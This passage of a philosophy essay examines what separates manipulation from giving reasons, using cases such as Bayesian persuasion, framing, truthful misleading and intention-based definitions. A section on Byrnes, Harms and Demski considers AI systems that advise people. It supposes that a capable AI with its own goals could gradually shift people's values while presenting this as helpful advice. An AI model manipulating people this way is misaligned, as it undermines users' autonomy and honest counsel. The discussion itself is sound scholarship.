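An emotivist can also distinguish attitudes changed by facts from attitudes changed by pressure, and Stevenson contrasted reasons with persuasion for a similar purpose. Allan (2015) complains in *A Defence of Emotivism* that most of Stevenson's critics have read him too hastily, and the complaint seems justified here.

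Stevenson's contrast has a gap, however, because he counted any factual statement as a reason if the speaker thinks it likely to alter attitudes. His colleague Richard Brandt imagined a man who turns against socialised medicine because supporting it would get him thrown out of his favourite club. On Stevenson's definition, the threat to his membership is as much a reason as any fact about hospitals. Similarly, Helen might tell Paul that his friends will call him a coward if he keeps quiet. This may be true, but it is also a way of pressuring him.

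Stevenson replied that calling a consideration irrelevant means saying it ought not to influence the judgment. This is itself a moral judgment, and he had set out to describe moral argument without taking sides in it. An emotivist can therefore say that the man should ignore his club and that Helen should leave Paul's friends out of it.

MacIntyre could answer that, on the emotivist's own theory, this criticism is just another attempt to change someone's attitudes. That is right, but it is equally true of the judgment that cruelty is wrong, so the objection is to emotivism about morality in general. It doesn't show that emotivists can't distinguish the two kinds of influence, although they can't say that the difference matters independently of anyone's attitudes. MacIntyre's own contrast also depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, since it concerns whether Helen offers reasons that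 she takes to be good. An emotivist can ask whether the lease would matter to Helen if she were in Paul's place, or whether she mentions it only because it will influence him.

### Advice for the hearer's sake

Kim explains the difference between guiding and influencing by what the speaker intends, and divides directives into two classes. Speaker-first directives, such as orders and demands, typically serve the speaker's interests or role, and speakers often need not justify them. Speakers issue hearer-first directives, such as advice and warnings, for the hearer's sake, and should be ready to give reasons. A rough way to tell them apart is whether the hearer can be blamed for refusing. An employee who ignores a manager's order is usually open to blame, but Helen can naturally add "take it or leave it" to her advice, and Paul does not wrong her if he ignores it.

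On this account, moral advice is a hearer-first directive that invites the hearer to deliberate about moral reasons, for the hearer's own sake and for morality's. Helen gives Paul moral advice if she intends to advise him and to help him think the matter through. If Paul mistakes her advice for an order and phones his sister without thinking, she has still advised him, though it is doubtful that she has guided him.

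Kim disagrees with Hare, who thought that we can tell people what to do without trying to produce any effect in them. The philosopher Mikhail Kissine, who sides with Hare on this point, gives the example of a boss who orders her secretary to type a letter because she expects him to refuse and wants a reason to fire him. Kissine says that the order is genuine although she doesn't intend it to make him type the letter. Kim replies that the boss does need the letter, and so has two conflicting intentions. But if she had no use for the letter, she would apparently still have given the order, and the secretary could still lose his job for ignoring it.

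Kim's claim is more convincing for advice, because an adviser may intend some effect other than compliance. Helen may be certain that Paul won't call his sister and still want him to think about calling her. If she didn't care whether he thought about it, it would be odd to say she was trying to advise him.

The contrast between guiding and influencing is less clear. Kim defines guiding by the speaker's intention and influencing by its effects, and accepts that a speaker can do both at once. Kim argues that advice aims primarily at guidance because advisers are often willing to retract it when the hearer objects that it doesn't suit them. But a friend who very much wanted to influence the hearer for their own good would also retract the advice on learning that it was bad for them.

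Kim also acknowledges that "hearer-first" combines two things that don't always occur together: the directive being meant to benefit the hearer, and the speaker wanting deliberation rather than compliance. A parent who orders a child to take medicine wants compliance for the child's sake. Similarly, Helen might invent a second theft to frighten Paul into calling because she thinks he will never forgive himself if he doesn't. Or she might want the partner's job and give Paul accurate, relevant reasons that she is happy for him to weigh. The invented theft looks far more manipulative, even though it is meant for Paul's benefit. How Helen tries to affect Paul's thinking therefore seems to matter more for identifying manipulation than whose interests she wants to serve.

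Kim considers a speaker who knows that the hearer reasons badly and encourages the hearer to think independently, hoping this will produce an immoral decision. Kim says this looks more like manipulation or influence than genuine moral advice. Helen could do this to Paul if she wanted the thefts to stay secret and knew that he tends to talk himself out of difficult conversations. She could say, "Think it over carefully. It's your decision," and a friend who wanted to help him might use the same words.

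## True statements chosen for the action they will produce

Like Helen's advice to think it over, version (c) of the train remark doesn't reveal why the speaker chose those words. The last train does leave at ten, so the guest can't accuse the host of lying, but the host mentions it so that the guest will miss another visitor. Anything manipulative about the remark must come from why the host chose this truth or how that choice affects the guest.

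Economists study such choices with models in which a sender controls what a receiver learns, and the receiver then decides what to do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He has to convince a judge who draws exactly the conclusions the evidence supports.

### The prosecutor and the judge

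The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. The prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts and 0 if she acquits. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Because the judge regards the two possible mistakes as equally bad, she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor wants.)

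The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. He must report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. If it reveals nothing, she always acquits, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If it always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty and acquits the rest.

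The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it always incriminates the guilty, but also incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7 and clears them otherwise. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. By Bayes's rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise a probability in light of evidence, the judge calculates

P(guilty | incriminating result) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

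That is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

The fraction 3/7 is the highest that works. If the investigation incriminated innocent people more often, an incriminating result would leave the probability of guilt below 0.5, and the judge would acquit everyone. Clearing some of the guilty wouldn't help the prosecutor either, because he would lose those convictions and make incriminating results less convincing.

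Bayes's rule limits what the prosecutor can achieve. The judge's beliefs after the investigation, weighted by how often she reaches each one, must average to the 0.3 she started with. Here she ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor can't make her more suspicious on average, but he can choose how her suspicion is spread across cases. He gains because she convicts once her belief in guilt reaches 0.5. Raising her belief from 0.5 to 0.9 would win him no more convictions, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0 loses him none, since she would have acquitted at 0.3 anyway.

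Kamenica and Gentzkow also show this geometrically. A graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt stays at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. An investigation with two possible results can give the prosecutor any average payoff on a straight line between two points of the graph. The line from no chance of guilt (payoff 0) to an even chance (payoff 1) has a height of 0.6 at the judge's starting belief of 0.3. In general, they find that a sender can gain if the receiver would not already do what the sender wants, and if small changes in belief would not change the receiver's action.

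The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everybody without an investigation. But she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of acquitting 30 guilty ones.

A judge who thought it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one would convict only if the chance of guilt were above 50%. If she required a probability of 0.9, the prosecutor could incriminate only one innocent defendant in 21, but he would still get convictions in a third of all cases rather than 30%. Robertson finds that the prosecutor benefits even if the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided he doesn't underestimate how averse she is. An investigation designed for a judge with a threshold of 0.5 would win no convictions from one with a threshold of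 0.6.

### Whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a sender who intends to manipulate the receiver's action for his own benefit. The description fits the prosecutor, who doesn't care who is guilty and deliberately avoids finding out more than suits him. But he says nothing false, the judge makes no mistake in reasoning, and she knows what he is trying to do, so definitions of manipulation that require a hidden aim or a faulty reason would not cover what he does.

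The prosecutor might still be engaging in what Noggle calls situational manipulation, as Smith does to get a bed at the clinic. He arranges the evidence so that convicting becomes a reasonable choice for the judge. Unlike Smith, he does this by giving her information about the question she has to decide.

Now suppose the judge doesn't know how the prosecutor designed the investigation and assumes it was a routine one, which incriminates only one innocent person in ten. After an incriminating result, she would put the probability of guilt at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or about 81%, when it is really 50%. The prosecutor's report of the result is still true, but he is now relying on her to overestimate how strongly it indicates guilt, and it seems natural to say he is manipulating her.

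Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a conversation in which someone exploits the same kind of ignorance. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as reasons to doubt her strong pro-choice position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, and leaves the facts out to make sure he reaches what she believes is the right conclusion. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". Anna's arguments may all be sound, but Bob wants to weigh everything he would consider relevant before deciding, and she has secretly prevented him from doing so.

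If she left the facts out only to save time for better arguments, or to keep the discussion from getting sidetracked, Breakey would not call it rational manipulation. Bob's reasonable expectations also matter. People know that salespeople present one side of the case, and courts tell jurors that the rules exclude certain kinds of evidence. A hearer who expects omissions can allow for them, look elsewhere, or end the conversation.

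By this standard, the prosecutor isn't rationally manipulating the informed judge, but she can do only some of what Breakey thinks such knowledge allows. In the model, she can discount an incriminating result but can't order a better investigation. Her knowledge keeps her from being overconfident, but it doesn't stop the prosecutor from getting his way. The main objection to his conduct seems to be that a prosecutor has a duty to look for the truth, which he could violate without manipulating anybody.

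Disclosure rules alone would not solve this problem. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the United States Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. A prosecutor can obey that rule and still avoid ordering a test that might produce such evidence. In their model, he does as well when he may keep quiet as when he must report everything, so long as the judge knows which investigation he chose and can verify whatever he says. She can then draw her own conclusions from his silence.

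In other cases, the speaker knows the truth and decides only how much of it to reveal. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) examines senders whose messages may leave several possibilities open, as long as the true one is among them. A job applicant who has managed two people could truthfully say "fewer than ten". In this model, a sender can do as well as one who committed to a disclosure plan in advance if and only if that plan would never leave him worse off than revealing everything.

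### Misleading by saying too little

A hearer who doesn't expect omissions may fill the gaps with something false. Anne Reboul (2021), in *Truthfully Misleading*, gives the example of a parent who asks whether Peter has finished his homework and hears that he has done some exercises. "Some" doesn't exclude "all", but people normally use the stronger word when they can. The parent concludes either that Peter hasn't finished or that the speaker doesn't know whether he has. If the speaker knows that Peter has finished, both conclusions are false, although the answer is true.

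She also discusses a real exchange in which a lawyer asked a man named Bronson whether he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. Bronson answered that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account. In 2012 Jérôme Cahuzac, the French budget minister, took the riskier course of telling parliament outright that he had never had a foreign account, and people soon discovered several.

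Speakers have good reasons to choose Bronson's method. They can point out that what they said was true and deny that they meant anything more. They can sometimes plead ignorance, though Bronson could not plausibly do so about his own accounts. The method may also make the false conclusion more convincing, because people tend to trust their own inferences more than what others tell them. But hearers may not draw the conclusion.

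Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge a speaker less harshly for misleading them than for lying to them. Reboul describes a 2018 study in which participants learned that a speaker had given them false information. They were more inclined to punish the speaker, and less willing to trust the speaker again, if the false information had been asserted rather than only implied. If the speaker had taken it for granted, as in remarking that John has stopped drinking when he never drank, participants reacted much as they did to an assertion. These results concern how people assign blame, so they don't establish that implying something false is less manipulative than stating it.

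Reboul defines manipulation in communication by who benefits. A speaker manipulates a hearer if the speaker benefits from getting the hearer to do or believe something the hearer otherwise wouldn't have, whether or not the hearer loses anything by it. That covers Bronson, but also the tired host in version (b), who benefits when the guest takes an open hint to leave. It would even cover a surgeon who benefits when a nurse follows an order to clamp an artery. Her definition is better at identifying a motive for misleading people than at distinguishing manipulation from ordinary requests.

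### Framing and nudges

Speakers can also influence people without leaving anything out. If 90% of patients survive an operation, 10% die, and anyone who hears one figure can work out the other. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear the survival rate. The informed judge would respond identically to both descriptions because they are true in exactly the same circumstances, so the effect must come from something other than the information.

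In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) imagines how a doctor could use this. Ms. Jackson is ninety and probably has less than six months to live. She insists on an expensive treatment for a condition that isn't life-threatening, and Dr. Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it. To avoid a painful conversation, he tells her that 10% of patients don't survive the treatment. She decides it's too risky and "refuses" it. If he had told her that 90% survive, she would have kept demanding it.

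Gorin thinks it plausible that the doctor has manipulated her, and this seems right. She makes the decision he wanted because of how he phrased a fact, and would have decided differently based on the fact alone. Yet her belief about the death rate is true. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, denies that all manipulation is deceptive, citing openly emotional manipulation and advertising that manipulates without deceiving anyone.

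True stories can be manipulative. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) models a politician who can either disclose a piece of evidence or tell an emotional story that affects which past experiences a voter recalls. Only the story counts as manipulation in this model. The voter takes into account that the politician chose to tell it, but it still changes what she remembers. A politician who carefully selected which evidence to disclose would not count as a manipulator, so manipulation in this model depends on how the message affects the voter, not on what the politician wants from her.

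Framing doesn't always interfere with a person's reasoning. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient who can't bring herself to make the decision she would endorse on reflection. A doctor might use the framing effect to help her make it. Gorin still counts this as manipulation, but one could also say that the frame does what her own judgment would do if she weren't depressed.

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler recommend nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences that people deliberately introduce to get others to make better choices. Even nudges that only provide information or make it easier to understand may manipulate people, because somebody has to decide which information to provide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nutrition labels may lead shoppers to think more about health and less about taste. A shopper can read on the label that a cake has 400 calories,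 which is relevant, but not how much people enjoy eating it.

Defenders of nudging often reply that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. A surgeon has to give the odds of an operation as a survival rate or a death rate, and a surgeon who gives both must put one first. They argue that if patients will hear one framing or another anyway, choosing it deliberately isn't manipulative.

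The encyclopedia's answer is the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, making the rival late for his interview. Jones had to bump into some people, but that doesn't excuse him for bumping his rival on purpose.

The reply shows that the argument from inevitability fails, but it doesn't show that choosing a frame is always manipulative. Jones could have stopped aiming at his rival, whereas the surgeon will put one figure first even if she tosses a coin to choose it. But she can avoid relying on the patient's reaction to the order. She might give both figures, explain that they mean the same thing, and ask whether the decision would be different if she had started with the other. Dr. Rasmussin could not have done this, because his plan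 depended on Ms. Jackson not making the comparison.

### Explaining to a hearer whose choice matters to the speaker

In another of Gorin's cases, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who will inherit money when Jacques dies, presents him with the best arguments for atheism he can find. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them, and kills himself. Gorin concludes that people can manipulate others using only good reasons or sound arguments.

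Jacques may have reasoned badly, since losing his faith didn't give him a good reason to die, but James did not cause that mistake. A philosophy teacher might give Jacques the same arguments without manipulating him, so the difference seems to lie in what James was trying to achieve. If so, a record of the conversation alone would not show whether anyone had manipulated Jacques.

Honest speakers usually care about the outcome too, and they must also choose what to say. A doctor who explains an operation will simplify, leave out most of what she knows, and emphasise the points she thinks the patient most needs to grasp. Someone trying to sell the operation would also simplify, omit and emphasise, so requiring both to be truthful doesn't distinguish them.

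A more promising test is whether the patient understands the situation better afterwards. But understanding can be hard to measure, and a speaker whose success depends on passing the test has a reason to produce whatever state of mind counts as understanding. The test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a patient thinks that treatment A works for 60% of people and treatment B for 70%, when the true figures are 40% and 50%. A doctor with a financial interest in A tells her the truth about B and says nothing about A. She now has one accurate belief instead of none, but she switches from the better treatment to the worse one.

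In this example, we can at least say which treatment is better, because we know the patient wants to recover. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, considers hearers whose goals can themselves change. He works on giving advanced AI systems safe motivations and would like them to counsel people without manipulating them, but he argues that there may be no principled way to define the difference between counsel and manipulation.

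### Hearers without settled goals

Byrnes points out that if Bob tricks Ahmed into pressing a button, we ordinarily treat the result as Bob's doing, because we trace it to Bob's will, not Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks this assumes that a person's will has no earlier causes, when in fact Ahmed's deepest desires come from his biology and circumstances, including what other people have told him. The better someone can predict how Ahmed will respond to influence, the harder it becomes to say which of Ahmed's decisions are really his own.

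Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. We can't tell whether influence was manipulative by asking hearers afterwards if they are happy with the change, since a successfully brainwashed person would be happy with it.

A commenter on his post replied that we can describe Bob's trick without assuming anything about free will. Bob gives Ahmed a false belief that predictably leads Ahmed to act as Bob wants. This description seems right for deception, but it doesn't help with true statements that change what a person wants.

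Max Harms proposed, as a stopgap, comparing what people want after talking to an AI system with what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage even harmless conversations about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that ordinary facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant people's ultimate values, not their plans. Under this proposal, a system could change his plan to visit a shop by telling him it had closed, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection.

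The distinction helps, but it doesn't separate counsel from manipulation. A vivid and accurate account of a pig farm, like the descriptions of poverty that Stevenson defended, might be something a person ought to hear. Under Harms's rule, such appeals are suspect because they change a person's values, even if the change is for the better.

One could instead ask what a person would want after unlimited reflection in good conditions. A speaker would then count as counselling someone if they brought that person closer to those conclusions. Byrnes takes this idea seriously but doubts that such reflection has a definite result or that it would lead everyone to true beliefs.

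Abram Demski, in *Legitimate Deliberation*, offers a way to judge a change from the hearer's present point of view. Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects that she would adopt it on learning what it was. In terms of probabilities,

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p.

Bob can also be Alice's own future self. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should always endorse their future opinions in this way. There are exceptions, such as the opinions they expect to have when drunk. But we can still ask whether Alice, before a conversation, would trust the views she expects to hold after it. She might trust the views she would form by talking to a knowledgeable friend but not those she would form during an evening with a cult recruiter, even if she expected to be happy with both.

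This test suits people whose goals are unsettled, because Alice doesn't need to know what she will eventually want. But she has to predict fairly well how a conversation will affect her, and people who consent to therapy sometimes conclude later that the therapist manipulated them. The test also doesn't explain why some changes deserve Alice's trust and others don't.

### Speakers who don't mind what the hearer ends up wanting

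Byrnes also considers making the speaker indifferent to the outcome. An AI system would give people relevant information without preferring that they want one thing over another. They might change their goals in response, but nobody would have chosen the information to bring about that change. This would exclude the host in version (c) and James, because both had a particular outcome in mind.

Byrnes thinks the proposal has much in its favour but rejects it. He wants advanced AI systems to discover important and unfamiliar things and explain them to people, and he doubts that anyone can explain such things well without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and looks for a better explanation, which means working towards a particular state of the pupil's mind. That state is supposed to be a belief, but what people believe affects what they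 want.

The objection shows that a good explainer must care about some of what happens in the hearer's mind, but not that the explainer must care what the hearer decides. Another commenter suggested that an AI system could aim for people to fully understand the evidence and arguments without trying to influence their conclusions. A doctor can work hard to make sure a patient understands two treatments and still have no preference about which one the patient chooses.

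This seems to be the best version of the remedy, but it needs a standard for deciding what people should understand. A speaker with no preferred outcome could make sure Paul fully understood the risks of telling his sister about the thefts but never mention the risks of keeping quiet, which would give him a badly skewed picture. Lack of concern can itself be a fault, and on Michael Klenk's indifference view it can help make influence manipulative.

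Being unconcerned with what the listener ends up wanting isn't necessary for avoiding manipulation either. Someone who hopes a friend will stop wanting to gamble can say so openly, explain why, and listen to the reply. This speaker cares very much what the friend ends up wanting, but doesn't seem to be manipulating them.

A third commenter proposed checking whether the outcome depends on who the hearer is. An AI system that wants the future to contain as many pink ponies as possible will find some argument to bring each listener to the same conclusion, whatever their starting point. Counsel, by contrast, should lead people with different values to different decisions. The test works less well for questions of fact, since a good geometry teacher also tries to bring every pupil to the same theorem. But when the hearer is making a choice, the test identifies a feature that many of these cases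 share. Dr. Rasmussin, for example, settled on the outcome before he spoke to Ms. Jackson, then picked whichever true figure would lead her to it.

Byrnes argues persuasively that no definition can separate informing from manipulating only by comparing what people want before and after a conversation, but this doesn't show that the distinction is empty. We can tell that Dr. Rasmussin exploited a framing effect without deciding what Ms. Jackson should ultimately want, and that Anna withheld facts Bob would have considered relevant. Clear cases like these are enough for many everyday judgments. They may not be enough for Byrnes's purpose, because a capable AI system with its own goals could gradually shift people's values while calling this helpful advice.

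The table below separates a speaker's aim from whether the speaker manipulates. The prosecutor belongs in the bottom row because he wants a verdict, but his column depends largely on whether the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

| | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at belief** | The host answers the guest's question about the last train. | Bronson mentions his company's Swiss account so that the lawyer will conclude he never had one himself. |
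| **Aimed at action** | A surgeon tells a nurse to clamp an artery. | Dr. Rasmussin quotes the death rate so that Ms. Jackson will refuse the treatment. |

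## Accounts that define manipulation by what the speaker intends

Bronson hides from the lawyer that he has answered a different question, and Dr. Rasmussin hides from Ms. Jackson why he quoted the death rate. Several philosophers think that an intention to conceal is what makes someone a manipulator. Others look for an intention that the hearer go wrong in some way, or an intention to get one's way by pressure. These are all intention-based accounts, since they imply that nobody manipulates without a particular intention.

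### Communicating and merely influencing

Hidden intentions were first raised as a problem for Grice's theory of meaning, which was not about manipulation. In 1964 Peter Strawson described someone who meets all three of Grice's conditions but still doesn't tell anybody anything. Stephen Schiffer gave a version of the case in 1972. A man wants a friend to believe that a house the friend may buy has rats, so he lets a rat loose in it. He knows that the friend is watching him and that the friend thinks he hasn't noticed.

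The friend saw where the rat came from and so can't treat it as evidence. But the man expects the friend to reason that nobody would go to such trouble unless the house really had rats. He therefore intends the friend to believe that the house has rats, intends the friend to recognize this intention, and relies on that recognition. He hides the fact that he knows the friend is watching, so that the friend will think the trick was meant to go unnoticed.

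Strawson proposed a fourth clause, that the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise the second intention. The man with the rat fails this test. Schiffer argued, however, that a more elaborate plot could satisfy the fourth clause and still hide an intention one level higher, and that a fifth clause would have the same problem. He held that speakers must intend their intentions to become mutual knowledge, meaning that the hearer knows them, the speaker knows that the hearer knows, and so on indefinitely. Grice preferred to rule out plans in which the speaker relies on a step in the hearer's reasoning while intending the hearer to think that the speaker isn't relying on it.

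Either condition separates communicating with people from merely influencing them, but neither defines manipulation. A parent who leaves a good novel where a bored child will find it hides their purpose and tells the child nothing, yet few people would call that manipulation. The host in version (c) of the train remark openly communicates that the last train leaves at ten, but hides a further aim that is not part of what the host means. If concealment explains what is wrong with version (c), it must be concealment of aims like this one.

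### Hiding the purpose

In *A theory of manipulative speech*, D'Ambrosio (2026) builds his account from two norms he finds in Grice's work. A manipulative speaker violates the norm of cooperativity by furthering her own goals at the expense of the audience's. She violates the norm of publicity by intending her speech to look cooperative and taking steps to ensure it does. The two violations must be deliberate and coordinated. D'Ambrosio sums this up as "covertly strategic speech" and bases a definition of propaganda on it.

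Requiring both violations excludes some innocent cases. A barrister who cross-examines a hostile witness openly pursues a goal against the witness's interests. Someone who asks a friend "Are you free on Saturday?" to arrange a surprise party hides the purpose of the question, but the friend isn't harmed. Bronson fits the definition well because he pretends to help the lawyer find out about his bank accounts while doing the opposite.

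The definition is harder to apply to manipulators who mean well. If Helen invents a second theft for Paul's own good, it isn't obvious that she is furthering her goals at the expense of his. D'Ambrosio could reply that Paul also has the goal of basing his decision on accurate information. That is reasonable, but then almost any deception will count as at the hearer's expense, and the first violation will rule out few cases.

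Other philosophers define manipulation entirely by concealment. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence". As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects. Ms. Jackson knows that Dr. Rasmussin gave her the death rate, but not how hearing it in that form affected her judgment. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen 2023) has another example that fits. A drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to think that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen argues that the company manipulates their judgment without deceiving them, since a colour isn't a statement that could be false.

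In version (c), though, the influence is easy to see. The guest leaves because the last train is at ten, and would say so if asked. Only the speaker's reason for mentioning the train is hidden. Radim Bělohrad's account fits this case better, because it concerns the aims the influencer pretends to have. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2019), he argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions, which makes it presumptively immoral. He writes that "the manipulator always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions." Iago, who destroys Othello while posing as his friend, is an example. James is another, if he presented his arguments for atheism to Jacques as a contribution to an honest discussion.

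Gregory Whitfield proposed a similar definition in 2020. On his view, a manipulator intentionally tries to get someone to want or do something other than what the manipulator believes to be that person's will, using methods that "obscure and render deniable" the manipulator's intentions. Getting people to do what one believes they already want to do is therefore not manipulation.

Cohen objects that someone can hide an intention without deceiving anyone about it. A customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she wants a vase deceives him only if he is entitled to expect an explanation. By this reasoning, the host in version (c) deceives the guest only if the host pretends to be concerned about the journey home, or if a guest can expect to hear about other visitors. Whitfield's definition doesn't depend on whether the host deceives the guest, since it requires only methods that obscure the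 intention.

### Manipulation in plain view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues against the covertness accounts with the cases of a teenager who nags for a new phone and adolescents who urge a friend to smoke. They hide nothing, yet people commonly describe nagging and peer pressure as manipulative. In one of Cohen's cases, a mother dislikes a trivial decision her daughter has made and asks how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and admits that it tends to work anyway. In another, Dan feels too lazy to do a maths problem, so he tells John that it is beyond him but that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows that he has a weakness for this sort of flattery, but he still solves the problem.

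Bělohrad grants that a victim may see through the manipulator, but says that what matters is whether the manipulator could be explicit about her intentions. Cohen answers that announcing a guilt trip is different from carrying one out, so it proves little if the announcement has no effect. Cohen also thinks that some manipulators can be explicit. His example is the open-label placebo, a pill that the doctor tells the patient is a placebo and that still helps, according to a growing body of evidence.

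The placebo is a doubtful example, because a doctor who explains everything and leaves the choice to the patient doesn't seem to manipulate anyone in the objectionable sense. Cohen's other point is better. The daughter already knows what her mother would announce, so Bělohrad needs to explain why it should matter whether the mother could say it aloud.

His second reply is that influence people can see but can't resist is coercion. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) notes that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum similarly sort open influence into coercion and persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. Cohen tests the idea on seduction. If open seduction were coercion, an unfaithful husband could escape all blame by showing that his lover had made her intentions clear. Cohen also imagines a wife who seduces her husband to keep him at home. The husband starts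 pretending that he has to go out, she realises what he is doing, and both decide to carry on. On this view, each would be coercing the other. In a milder case, drug companies send attractive representatives to charm doctors into prescribing their products. The doctors know why the representatives are attentive, and it would be absurd to say that anyone forced them to prescribe.

Cohen adds that people usually have more control over how they respond to an influence when they see it for what it is. If open seduction were coercive, hidden seduction should be even more coercive, which nobody who defends this reply wants to say. These arguments seem to show that at least some manipulation is open and not coercive.

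Whitfield offers a different defence, that a manipulator needs only plausible deniability. The mother could insist that she was just telling her daughter how she felt. But the encyclopedia casts doubt on whether nagging and peer pressure depend on deniability, and a teenager who has asked for a phone every day for a month can't plausibly deny wanting one.

Deniability also seems too common to be enough for manipulation. The host in version (b) could later say that the hint was only a remark about trains, but the host isn't obscuring anything, since the guest is supposed to take the hint. By that standard, ordinary tact would often count as manipulation.

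A speaker who has deniability can also exploit it. *Manipulative underspecification* (2025) describes what it calls "pied piping", in which a speaker leaves several interpretations open and commits to one after seeing how the audience reacts. A host could do this with the remark about the train, treating it as information if the guest looks hurt and as a hint if the guest reaches for a coat. This host seems more manipulative than one who simply hopes the guest will understand.

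### Intending that the hearer go wrong

If manipulation can be open, perhaps it is identified by the effect the speaker wants to have on the hearer's thinking. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers someone "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", knowing them to be bad. Iago does this when he presents Desdemona's missing handkerchief as a sign that she has been unfaithful, but James does not if he believes his arguments for atheism are sound.

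Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, notes that some manipulators don't offer reasons. He starts from eight cases that he wants one definition to cover. In one, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn the stones into bread. In another, an adult sulks until a friend gives in. In a third, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students reportedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway.

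Noggle compares belief, desire and emotion to levers that a manipulator can operate, each of which has ideal settings:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to them when, and only when, they are relevant to the situation.
- Desires should fit what the person believes there is most reason to do.
- Emotions should be appropriate, and should make things stand out in proportion to their importance.

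A person acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting, or further away than it already is. Skinner's students gave him a desire to approach the door without giving him any reason to. The definition covers attempts, so Satan acts manipulatively even though Christ refuses the bread.

Noggle's account of sulking explains how manipulation can be open. Hansel wants Chinese food and Gretel wants Lebanese. They have agreed to take turns choosing and it is Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks. He wants her sympathy to make his preference count for more in her decision than it ought to. She already knows what he would like, so he isn't trying to give her a new belief, and he doesn't need to hide what he is doing.

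The same methods are innocent if the speaker is trying to move the levers toward the settings he or she thinks are right. A speaker may describe starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. A psychologist may use conditioning to help a patient want what the patient already believes is worth wanting. Noggle calls this non-rational counselling. The term would also cover Stevenson's sympathetic speaker, provided he or she thinks the listener ought to care more about the poor.

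Noggle and Gorin disagree about whether a doctor manipulates a severely depressed patient by using a framing effect to help her. By Noggle's definition this isn't manipulation, because the doctor is trying to bring her desires into line with her own judgment.

Later definitions define the fault in terms of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Gorin's 2018 description of manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", which need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality. That could apply to James, if he would have used a bad argument just as readily as a good one to bring about Jacques's death. Jason Hanna's 2015 definition, offered for at least some types of manipulation, would not apply to James, because it requires "the intentional use of nonrational means of influence" that affect the target's deliberation for the worse, and James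 used sound arguments.

Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to act for reasons rather than bypassing it. They use it to undermine people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The victim may fail to do what there is reason to do, or may do it for the wrong reason. The second can happen even when the manipulator means well. For example, a physician may get a patient to take a drug she needs by inventing a frightening consequence of leaving her illness untreated, but the patient then takes the drug because of something untrue.

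The encyclopedia objects that accounts like these have to specify which reasons they refer to. If Helen gets Paul to call his sister by playing on his guilt, she may help him respond to a moral reason while making him neglect a self-interested one, such as keeping out of a family quarrel. Whether she has undermined his response to his reasons depends on which reason should take priority.

### Whose standards count

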